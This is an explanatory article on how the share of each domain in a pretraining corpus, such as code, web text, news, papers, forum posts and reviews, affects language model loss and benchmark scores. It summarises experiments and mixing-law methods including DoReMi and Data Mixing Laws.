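# How the mixture of domains in a pretraining corpus affects language model performance

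## Domains, mixture weights and measures of performance

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, given the text before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model and uses by far the most data. Developers gather a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) step by step to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The text comes from several kinds of source, such as web pages, news, scientific papers, program code, forum posts and reviews. The share of each kind affects what the finished model does well, and researchers vary the shares to find out on which tasks the model improves and on which it gets worse.

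### Dividing a corpus into domains

A domain is a group of training texts that share a source or topic, such as code from GitHub or posts from Reddit. Dividing text by source is the older practice and takes little work, because the text already comes grouped that way. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a guide from NVIDIA, lists about 2 trillion tokens by source. The English part has 889 billion tokens of web pages, 94 billion of news, 59 billion of conversation, 35 billion of books and 33 billion of scientific text. Source code adds 212 billion.

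Web pages dominate that list, and a source label does not distinguish among them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by topic and, separately, by format, meaning a page's style and venue. It defines 24 topics, such as health, politics, and science and technology, and 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and user review. Large language models labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels then sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, news articles 9.0%, comment sections 8.3%, academic writing 2.7% and user reviews 1.9%. On pages where the largest labelling model was confident, the classifier matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

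These figures show that source domains overlap. A corpus that is 40% web text and 15% news by source contains more than 15% news, because some of the web text is also news. If the web part resembled Wettig and colleagues' corpus, the true figure would be closer to 19%.

### Mixture weights and displacement

Mixture weights are the fractions of training tokens that come from each domain. With n domains, the weights w_1 to w_n are zero or more and add up to one (Chen, Miao and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*). The usual baselines are equal weights for all domains and weights in proportion to how much text each domain has.

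The token budget is the total number of tokens in the training run. Developers normally fix it in advance because it largely determines the cost. With a fixed budget, raising one domain's share means lowering others. Suppose the budget is 100 billion tokens and the starting mixture is web 40%, news 15%, papers 15%, code 15%, forum 10% and reviews 5%. The developer raises code to 30% and shrinks the other five domains in proportion. Their combined share falls from 85% to 70%, so the developer multiplies each of their weights by 70/85, or about 0.824.

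| Domain | Starting mixture | Code at 30%, fixed budget | Code added on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 40.0B (40%) | 32.9B (32.9%) | 40.0B (32.9%) |
| News | 15.0B (15%) | 12.4B (12.4%) | 15.0B (12.4%) |
| Papers | 15.0B (15%) | 12.4B (12.4%) | 15.0B (12.4%) |
| Code | 15.0B (15%) | 30.0B (30%) | 36.4B (30%) |
| Forum | 10.0B (10%) | 8.2B (8.2%) | 10.0B (8.2%) |
| Reviews | 5.0B (5%) | 4.1B (4.1%) | 5.0B (4.1%) |
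| Total | 100B | 100B | 121.4B |

The extra 15 billion tokens of code displaced 7.1 billion tokens of web text, 2.6 billion each of news and papers, 1.8 billion of forum posts and 0.9 billion of reviews. Parmar and colleagues warn that performance may get worse on domains that lose weight. So if the new model does badly on questions about current events, the cause could be the added code or the missing news, and this comparison alone cannot show which.

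In the alternative, shown in the last column, the developer leaves the original corpus alone and adds 21.4 billion tokens of code, which brings code to 30%. The mixture weights are the same as in the fixed-budget run, but no domain loses any text and the run is 21% longer. A better result may then come from the longer run and have little to do with code. Statisticians know this problem from experiments on blends such as steel or plastics. *What is a mixture design?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the usual assumption of a mixture experiment, which is that the outcome depends only on the proportions and not on the total amount. That assumption is far from true for language models, so a clean comparison of mixtures holds the token budget constant.

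### Loss, perplexity, bits per byte and accuracy

Held-out loss is a model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) on text not used in training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A domain's loss is the average error over the held-out tokens from that domain.

Loss, perplexity and bits per byte (BPB) measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better for all three. Suppose a held-out snippet of code is four tokens and 16 bytes long, and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the errors are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39 nats. The loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^1.39 = 4, which is the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each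 time. BPB uses base-2 logarithms and divides the total error by the length in bytes. The errors are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so BPB is 8/16 = 0.5. BPB can be compared between models that split the same text into different numbers of tokens, while perplexity per token can't.

Mixture experiments often compute BPB on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Benchmark accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right, is a cruder measure. Two common benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions that need broad knowledge) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene). The probability a small model gives the right option might rise from 0.15 to 0.24 while the model still picks a wrong one. BPB then improves but accuracy stays the same, so researchers working with very small models tend to prefer BPB.

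The average loss over several domains can stay the same while the loss on each domain changes. Suppose the held-out set is half code and half news, and a model has a loss of 2.0 on each. If raising the share of code in the training data lowers the loss on code to 1.7 and raises the loss on news to 2.3, the average is still 2.0, although perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.5 on code and rises from 7.4 to 10 on news. If the held-out set were 90% news, the average would rise to 2.24, and the same change would appear harmful.

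Average accuracy can also hide a loss on an individual benchmark. When Wettig and colleagues chose topic weights to suit MMLU, a model of about 1.4 billion parameters went from 30.3% to 32.3% on MMLU but fell from 57.5% to 52.7% on HellaSwag. Its average over nine benchmarks still rose from 51.6% to 52.1%. Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. Their best mixture without quality filtering raised average accuracy to 54.6%, but perplexity on held-out text from the original corpus worsened from 12.1 to 12.6. This is not very surprising, because the held-out text had the old mixture and the model had trained on a new one.

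*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains from 16 sources, including 100 Reddit communities, 100 programming languages and 167 divisions of academic papers. The paper compared six models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on about 150 billion tokens, that differed only in their training corpus. Three of the corpora came purely from Common Crawl, and the perplexity of the models trained on them varied much more between domains than that of models whose corpora included curated sources. The model trained on C4, a filtered web corpus, had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of arXiv papers and 14 on an overlapping collection of academic papers. The arXiv set contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup scientists use for formulas, and the web filters had probably removed almost all text like it.

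Paloma is weaker as a guide to downstream performance, meaning how well a model does on tasks and benchmarks. Across the six models, lower perplexity on C4 text went with higher HellaSwag accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.77), but lower perplexity on the RedPajama source went with lower accuracy (0.94). Six models are few, and Magnusson and colleagues caution against reading much into these figures, because the models' benchmark rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to the next. Still, the results don't support relying on a single held-out set.

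### The standard scaling law

Model size and token budget affect loss in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for it. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal model would still have, because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from the limited number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them and E from over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

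The formula is most useful for dividing a fixed amount of computation, roughly proportional to N times D, between model size N and training tokens D. Minimising L under that constraint makes the best N grow as computation to the power b/(a+b) and the best D as computation to the power a/(a+b). Their fit put these powers at 0.46 and 0.54, so size and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. This gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now go far past that ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run.

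This law treats all tokens the same. Raising the share of code from 15% to 30% of 100 billion tokens changes neither N nor D, so the predicted loss stays the same. The mixture affects the prediction only through the constants, which are fitted to a particular corpus. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data, so the constants depend on the data. The law also has no term for text that a model trains on more than once; Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed. Mixing laws fill the first of these gaps by predicting loss from the mixture weights.

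### Designs for varying the shares

When the token budget is fixed, an experiment can estimate the effect of moving tokens from one domain to another, but not the value of a domain in isolation. Suppose the outcome is a constant plus a contribution from each domain, y = k + c_1w_1 + ... + c_nw_n. Because the weights add up to one, k equals k(w_1 + ... + w_n), and the formula becomes y = (k + c_1)w_1 + ... + (k + c_n)w_n, as NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* shows. No amount of data can therefore separate k from the c's. An experiment can still estimate the difference between two domains' coefficients, because k cancels out.

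In a **leave-one-domain-out** experiment, the researcher trains one model on the full mixture and one more for each domain, with that domain removed and the others scaled up to fill the budget. Six domains need seven runs. In the example, removing code raises the web share from 40% to 47.1%. The comparison shows whether the domain as a whole helps more than the data that replaces it, but not whether 5% or 30% would be better than 15%. It also undervalues domains with substitutes. If the web text contains a lot of news, dropping the news domain may do little harm, and dropping the web text may do little harm to news performance. Chen and colleagues describe UtiliMax, a method that scores domains through a series of these experiments, and note that the runs are expensive.

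A researcher can **vary one domain at a time**, for example by training models with code at 0%, 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the corpus and rescaling the other domains in proportion. The resulting curve shows the best share for code and any point where more code stops helping. The curve depends on how the other domains are rescaled, and taking the extra code entirely out of web text would give a different one. Separate curves for each domain also don't reveal interactions, such as code helping more when papers are plentiful. Combining the best share from each curve therefore may not give the best mixture, and those shares may not even add up to one.

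A researcher can train on an even grid of mixtures, which statisticians call a simplex-lattice design. The grid contains every combination of equally spaced domain shares that adds up to one. With q domains and m steps between 0 and 1, it needs (q+m−1)!/(m!(q−1)!) runs. Three domains in steps of a third need only 10 runs, but six domains need 252 in steps of 20% and 3,003 in steps of 10%. The results can be used to identify interactions between domains, through terms of the form c_ij·w_i·w_j. In NIST's example of a blended yarn, pure polyethylene and pure polystyrene had fitted stretch values of 11.7 and 9.4, while a half-and-half blend came out at 15.3. Besides the number of runs, the weakness of a grid is that many of the mixtures leave out at least one domain, whereas a real corpus nearly always contains all of them. With six domains, every mixture in steps of 20% leaves out at least one,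 and only 126 of the 3,003 mixtures in steps of 10% contain all six.

Researchers can choose mixtures by drawing them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, where each draw is a complete set of weights that adds up to one. They set the average mixture and a concentration, which controls how far draws stray from that average. With code at 15% on average, a concentration of 5 gives a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the code share, and a concentration of 100 gives under 4. Because all shares vary at once, a regression over many small runs can estimate every domain's effect together, including interactions if the formula includes them. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters this way. On 50 mixtures kept out of the fit, predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. The 512 runs took about 360 GPU-hours in total, roughly twice as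 many as one of their 1.4-billion-parameter models.

Dirichlet draws work less well with many domains. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) tested them with 24 and 288 domains, capping each domain at the largest share it could take before its text ran out. Every regression fitted well with 24 domains. With 288, draws at the usual settings repeatedly exceeded the caps, and the settings that avoided this produced mixtures so close to the average that outcomes barely differed. Even with 1,024 small models, the correlation between predicted and actual results was at most 0.39. The paper's alternative sets each domain to either zero or its cap, with at most one in between. A linear formula then fitted about as well as any other, and larger models trained on the resulting mixtures beat the best Dirichlet-based rival by 11% on average in benchmark accuracy, though with only one training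 run per mixture.

A design with only two levels per domain cannot detect diminishing returns between zero and the cap. This limitation hurt Baniecki and colleagues' results with 24 domains. For HellaSwag, their linear formula put nearly all the token budget into four domains, and the model scored 54.3%, the same as with the unmodified corpus. A formula that assumed diminishing returns spread the tokens over eight domains and raised the score to 56.8%.

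## Changing the share of one domain: code, forum text, papers, news and reviews

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued training RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words. It had already trained on 160 GB of English web pages, news, books and encyclopedia articles. They trained four copies further, each on a single domain: 7.6 billion tokens of biomedical papers, 8.1 billion of computer science papers, 6.7 billion of news articles or 2.1 billion of Amazon reviews. The chosen domain made up all of the data in this extra stage, so the experiment is an extreme case of raising one domain's share.

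RoBERTa's held-out loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers, from 1.63 to 1.34 on computer science papers and from 2.10 to 1.93 on reviews. On news it rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, probably because the model's original corpus already contained a lot of news.

The team then trained the copies on labelled examples for two classification tasks per domain. As a control, they also tried each task with a copy trained on an unrelated domain. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five runs. F1 combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct.

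| Task | RoBERTa | After training on the task's domain | After training on an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 (reviews) |
| Biomedical: role of each sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 (reviews) |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 (news) |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 (news) |
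| News: whether an article is highly partisan | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 (computer science) |
| News: topic of an article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 (computer science) |
| Reviews: whether a review is helpful | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 (biomedical) |
| Reviews: positive or negative film review | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 (biomedical) |

Training on the task's own domain raised scores on seven of the eight tasks. Training on a mismatched domain lowered five scores, left one unchanged and raised two, so the gains didn't come simply from more training. The largest changes are the least certain, because the partisanship test had only 65 articles and its scores varied by about 5 points between runs, and the citation test had only 139 examples. On the four tasks with thousands of test examples and large labelled training sets, training on the task's own domain added at most 1.4 points.

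Training on the wrong domain does more damage the less that domain resembles the task's own. News and reviews share 40% of their most common words, and a copy of RoBERTa trained further on news scored 65.5 and 95.0 on the two review tasks, about the same as plain RoBERTa. The experiment doesn't show whether raising reviews from 5% to 10% of a mixture would help, because every copy finished its training on a single domain.

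### Removing one domain from the Pile

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing individual domains from the Pile, a public 800 GB corpus from 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine domains and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus, then nine more models, each on the corpus minus one domain. Next, they further trained all ten models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on 27 others. The table gives the change in score relative to the model trained on the full Pile.

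| Domain removed | Share of corpus | Average | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (forums and chat) | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb (curated web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −5.8 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 |
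| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −5.8 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 |

Removing PubMed hurt performance on biomedical questions more than removing any other domain did, which agrees with the 2020 results. On academic questions, however, removing academic papers raised the score by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to web pages and books, which cover so many subjects that a model can still learn academic knowledge without the academic domain.

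Removing books also reduced the amount of toxic text the model generated (its toxicity score fell by 6.2) but made it slightly worse at recognising such text (by 1.3). Removing OpenWeb had nearly the same effect.

Longpre and colleagues did not replace the text they removed, so removing Common Crawl, the largest domain, also shrank the corpus by 27%, which may explain part of the 4.8 drop. The smaller differences may also be noise. Removing forum and chat text, about 1% of the corpus, raised the academic score by 3.5 and lowered the common-sense score by 3.5, which are large changes for so little text. All nine reduced models scored below the full-Pile model on common-sense questions. Perhaps every domain contributes, but the full-Pile model may just have scored high by chance.

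Later experiments also found that general text is hard to replace when a model must answer factual questions. Code can matter outside programming, despite its average of −0.1. Experiments that changed the code share in steps found sizeable gains on some tasks and losses on others, which offset each other in an average.

### Code in place of text, or on top of it

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran both kinds of experiment, replacing text with code and adding code to text. Their models had 374 million parameters. The text came from C4 and the code from the GitHub part of the Pile. In the replacement runs the token budget stayed at 132 billion while code went from 0% to 90%. In the addition runs every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text, and the total grew with the code share m:

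total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

The total is 165 billion tokens at 20% code and 264 billion at 50%, the highest share in these runs. To separate the effect of code from the effect of a longer run, the experiments also included text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds.

They tested the models on non-programming tasks and fitted a straight line to accuracy against code share for each task. The table gives the slopes as percentage points of accuracy per 10 percentage points of code. The first two tasks test whether a model can handle combinations of words and structures that were missing from its training on the task. The others come from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, and the models answered them without any extra training.

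| Task | Code replaces text | Code added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences with unfamiliar structure into formal notation | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −4.2 | −2.6 |
| Arithmetic, one digit | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Arithmetic, five digits | +1.2 | +4.0 |
| General knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Shared meaning of word parts | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning about fantasy scenarios | −0.5 | −0.6 |
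| Implied meaning in conversation | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Code helped when the answer had to follow a strict format. Petty and colleagues found that it made little difference to how often the models balanced their brackets, so the gain came from choosing the right contents. At 50% code, the fitted lines give 24% accuracy on the formal notation task with added code, against 15% with a text-only corpus of the same total length.

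In the same comparison on the passive-sentence task, where input and output are both ordinary English, models score 64% with added code and 82% with text alone.

General-knowledge scores fell when code replaced text, as expected when a model trains on less text, but they also fell in the addition runs, which kept all the text. In those runs, the fitted line drops from 24% with no code to about 19% at 50% code, although the second model trained on the same text and twice as many tokens overall. The code itself therefore interferes with knowledge. This effect may be specific to small models, which have little room to store facts, and the experiment didn't include a larger one.

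Arithmetic improved up to a code share of 40% to 50% in the replacement runs and then declined, so a straight line understates the early gain. The slopes in the addition runs are about three times as steep as in the replacement runs, but the longer run may account for some of the difference, and the paper's regression table has no text-only slopes for arithmetic. The table's R² column should give the share of variation the line explains, but it may give the unexplained share instead, because its values are closest to 1 where the slopes are closest to 0, the reverse of what one expects. If so, code share explains only about 30% of the variation in several of the strongest results.

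Petty and colleagues also tested whether code helps in general. Across the multiple-choice BigBench tasks in the replacement runs, the slopes varied between tasks much more than chance would produce (p = 0.0002), and the tasks that benefited most gained more than chance would produce (p = 0.006). The average slope did not change significantly. In their discussion, they call code helpful on balance, which is a bit stronger than this test supports.

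In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first posted in August 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues varied the share of code only by replacing text with it. They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Their text was cleaner than C4 for this purpose because they removed content from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They report relative changes, so a rise of 3.4% means, for example, a score going from 50.0 to 51.7.

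On 11 reasoning benchmarks in ordinary language, the model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% above the model with none. The benefit lasted up to about 75% code and then disappeared quickly, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the model with none. Scores on two sets of factual questions, used to measure world knowledge, fell from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores rose roughly linearly with the share of code, and the code-only model scored 2.6 times as high as the model with 25% code. With only one model per share, a difference of 3.4% is not far from what chance might produce, but the overall fall in knowledge is far too large to be explained that way.

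The order of the data also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues trained further models on 400 billion tokens. A model trained on 50% code throughout beat the text-only model by 3.2% on reasoning. A model that started on 50% code and finished on text with 10% code beat the text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and about 4% on world knowledge. Starting on pure code instead gave a similar reasoning gain but much lower world knowledge. Knowledge lost to early code can therefore be recovered later in the same run.

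The kind of code matters too. In runs that used only code, Aryabumi and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary GitHub code with something else:

| Replacement | Share of tokens | Reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Python problems with verified solutions | 10% | +9% | +44.9% |
| GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Markup such as HTML and Markdown | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |

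The programming tests were in Python, which favours the synthetic problems. The results for discussion threads and notebooks suggest that text about code can help reasoning even when it doesn't help programming. However, three ingredients changed at once.

Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the experiments on data order with models of 2.8 billion parameters and found the same ranking. They did not repeat the six code shares at that size, so the finding that 25% code is best comes only from the 470-million-parameter models. VentureBeat quotes the team as expecting the findings to hold for larger models and token budgets, which the team could not afford to test.

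### The code share in published models

Training many large models is too expensive for most researchers, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 openly available models released from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, token budget, architecture and mixture of domains. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a regression model made of many small decision trees to predict the score. Using architecture and data as predictors, in addition to size and token budget, reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, with the largest reduction on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

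They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. Above roughly 20% to 25% code, the predicted score rose on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and fell on several language benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Lambada. They concluded that 15% to 25% code balances coding and language performance, and that around 8% is best if only language tasks matter.

This is a correlation between models that differ in many ways. The models with the most code include ones built for programming, such as CodeGen, and their developers may have made other decisions that hurt language benchmarks. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in data and design. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and can't establish cause.

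They then trained four models of 460 million parameters in small controlled runs of 10 billion tokens each, the first tenth of a planned 100-billion-token schedule. The table gives the loss on correct answers, where lower is better.

| Code share | HumanEval | Lambada | Winogrande (pronouns) | ARC Challenge (science questions) | GSM8K (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 | 3.620 | 2.300 |
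| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 | 3.685 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 | 3.651 | 2.295 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 | 3.967 | 2.295 |

The ARC figure at 30% is identical to the Winogrande figure beside it and is probably a copying error. The other results match the regression's prediction. Going from 10% to 20% code lowers the programming loss by 12%, and further code lowers it very little. Results on the three language benchmarks are best at 10%, but on Lambada the difference between 10% and 30% is only 0.6%. Each share was tested with one short run, and the evidence for the gain on programming is much stronger than the evidence for the harm to language performance. None of the runs had less than 10% code, so they can't test the estimate of 8%.

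### Holding 70% of the corpus fixed

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, October 2026) studies which additions help a model that trains mostly on code. General Python code made up 70% of the tokens in every run. The remaining 30% combined three domains: OpenCodeInstruct, a set of programming instructions with solutions; a curated suite of 12 synthetic tasks, such as predicting a short program's output or finding a path through a grid; and 15 synthetic tasks that researchers commonly use as probes, such as copying a sequence or matching brackets. Rubin tested 15 mixtures of the three, changing each domain's share of that 30% in steps of 25 percentage points. The model used about 180 million parameters per token and trained on 15.7 billion tokens.

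After pretraining, every model trained briefly on OpenCodeInstruct and then attempted HumanEval. The score is the percentage of HumanEval's 164 problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts. A model pretrained only on general Python scored 16.5%.

| OpenCodeInstruct in the slice | Curated tasks in the slice | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
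| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

The curated tasks helped only as a small addition to OpenCodeInstruct. In the best mixture, OpenCodeInstruct made up 22.5% of the whole corpus and curated tasks made up 7.5%. A slice of only curated tasks did no better than more general Python. The probe tasks could also be useful in a mixture. A model trained with a slice of half probe tasks, a quarter OpenCodeInstruct and a quarter curated tasks solved 20.1%.

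These differences are small in absolute terms. The best mixture solved 37 problems, pure OpenCodeInstruct 32 and the Python-only model 27. For the three mixtures that combined all three domains, Rubin's 95% intervals for the gain over the Python-only model all include zero. The intervals reflect only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs. At five attempts per problem, though, the best mixture clearly outperforms both its neighbours in the table.

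Repetition may explain part of the drop at 100% OpenCodeInstruct. The dataset has 444,611 examples, so filling a slice of 4.7 billion tokens without repetition would take more than 10,000 tokens per example. Programming exercises are normally much shorter, so the run probably went through the dataset many times. The final training stage also used these examples, which gives OpenCodeInstruct an advantage in every comparison.

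Rubin also tested whether pretraining loss could be used to choose the mixture. ADO, an existing method, adjusts the weights while the model trains and gives more tokens to tasks whose loss is predicted to fall fastest. In all three 15.7-billion-token runs where it could change the domain weights, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to under 5% of the slice within the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. The resulting models scored 2.4, 4.9 and 11.0 percentage points below models that kept their starting mixture. Rubin separately measured which synthetic tasks respond to extra training, and found that 10 of the 12 curated tasks did, compared with 4 of the 15 probes. Yet a slice made only of curated tasks gave no gain on HumanEval, so a domain that a model learns easily does not necessarily improve its downstream performance.

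### Evidence for each domain

| Domain | From controlled runs | Only from comparing published models |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Better programming, arithmetic and formal output; worse factual recall | 15–25% as the best balance in models with billions of parameters |
| Papers | Biomedical papers help on biomedical tasks | None |
| Forum text | No clear effect | None |
| News | Little or no gain after further training on news | None |
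| Reviews | Small gains on tasks about reviews | None |
| General web text | Removing it hurts question answering, though the corpus also shrinks | More web-like text goes with less truthful answers |

The evidence is by far the best for code. Two teams changed its share in steps with a fixed token budget, and both found a loss of factual knowledge, but their models had fewer than 500 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also trained three small models with 30%, 50% and 90% web text. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 28.9%, 28.4% and 28.0% respectively. The total drop is about seven of 817 questions, so there is almost no controlled evidence that the share of web text affects truthfulness.

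Experiments on academic papers have either removed them from the corpus or trained on them alone. None raised the share of papers in steps, so they don't show which share is best or when adding more stops helping. Forum text made up only about 1% of the Pile, so removing it could not show much. DataDecide, a later collection of models trained on different corpora, includes some trained without Reddit or code.

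News is particularly hard to study because it overlaps with web text. Parmar and colleagues classified the pages in more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl and found that home pages, news articles and blogs together made up over 65% of them. Liu and colleagues' comparison of published models doesn't isolate the effect of news, because they counted news articles, forum threads and shopping pages all as web text.

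The evidence on reviews is even thinner. In the 2020 experiment, the only source, training on 2.1 billion tokens of Amazon reviews raised scores on two tasks by 1.4 and 0.4 points. Both tasks were about reviews, so the results don't show whether including reviews in a pretraining mixture would help or hurt a model on other tasks.

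## Data Mixing Laws and RegMix: predicting loss from many small runs

Changing one domain's share at a time shows which tasks respond to it, but a corpus with 7 or 22 domains needs a weight for each one. Training a large model on every plausible mixture would take too much compute, so researchers train small models and try to predict from them which weights will suit a large one.

### DoReMi: weights from one proxy model

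*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham et al., 2023) needs only two small runs. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *CausalMix* (2026).

The first run trains a reference model of 280 million parameters on the corpus's default mixture. The second trains a proxy model of the same size, which sees every domain equally often. At each step, the method computes each domain's excess loss, which is the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's. It multiplies the domain's weight by the exponential of the excess loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Two domains with equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 would move to 55% and 45%. The higher a domain's weight, the more its errors count in the proxy model's next update. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for the large model.

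The reference model is needed because some text is hard to predict however much of it a model reads, so a high loss alone is a poor reason to add text. The reference model also has a high loss on such text, so the excess loss stays small.

On the Pile, DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, the Common Crawl part, from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than one trained on the default mixture. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 of 200,000 steps. Its perplexity was lower on all 22 domains, including those whose share fell. The two small runs used 8% as much computation as the large one.

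However, the weights depend heavily on the proxy model. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's average log-perplexity then fell from 1.64 to 1.54, whereas weights from the smaller proxy lowered it to 1.40. Xie and colleagues suspect that their training procedure works less well at larger sizes, because the 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse than an ordinary model of its size.

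*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later tested DoReMi and several rivals with 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains. None of the methods consistently beat equal weights on average perplexity, and the worst result was 6.9 points worse than equal weights. Each method implies a formula for how the losses depend on the weights. DoReMi's formula ignores transfer between domains, since each domain affects only its own loss. The general form of these formulas fitted real runs well (an average R² of 0.969), but the methods often used the wrong coefficients.

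### Data Mixing Laws: an exponential formula

In *Data Mixing Laws* (2025, first posted in March 2024), Ye, Liu and colleagues estimate the coefficients from many small runs. They began with two domains from the Pile, GitHub code and Pile-CC web pages. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code, for 30 billion tokens each. After they subtracted a constant from a domain's loss, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in the domain's share. Each extra percentage point of a domain therefore removes the same fraction of the loss that is still reducible. They rejected a power law, the form of the standard scaling law, because it goes to infinity as a share approaches zero, while models have a finite loss on domains they never trained on.

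Data Mixing Laws then added books as a third domain and trained models on 32 mixtures. It fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of these and tested them on the other 8. The table gives each formula's average error in predicted loss on those 8.

| Formula | Coefficients per domain | Code | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, each with its own multiplier | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
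| Sum of exponentials with a shared multiplier | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| One exponential of a product of the weights | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| One exponential of a weighted sum | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Always guessing the middle of the observed range | – | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

The first and fourth formulas are about equally accurate, and Ye and colleagues chose the fourth because it has fewer coefficients:

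L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + ... + t_iM r_M)

L_i is the held-out loss on domain i, r_j is the mixture weight of training domain j, and M is the number of domains. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. The coefficient t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i.

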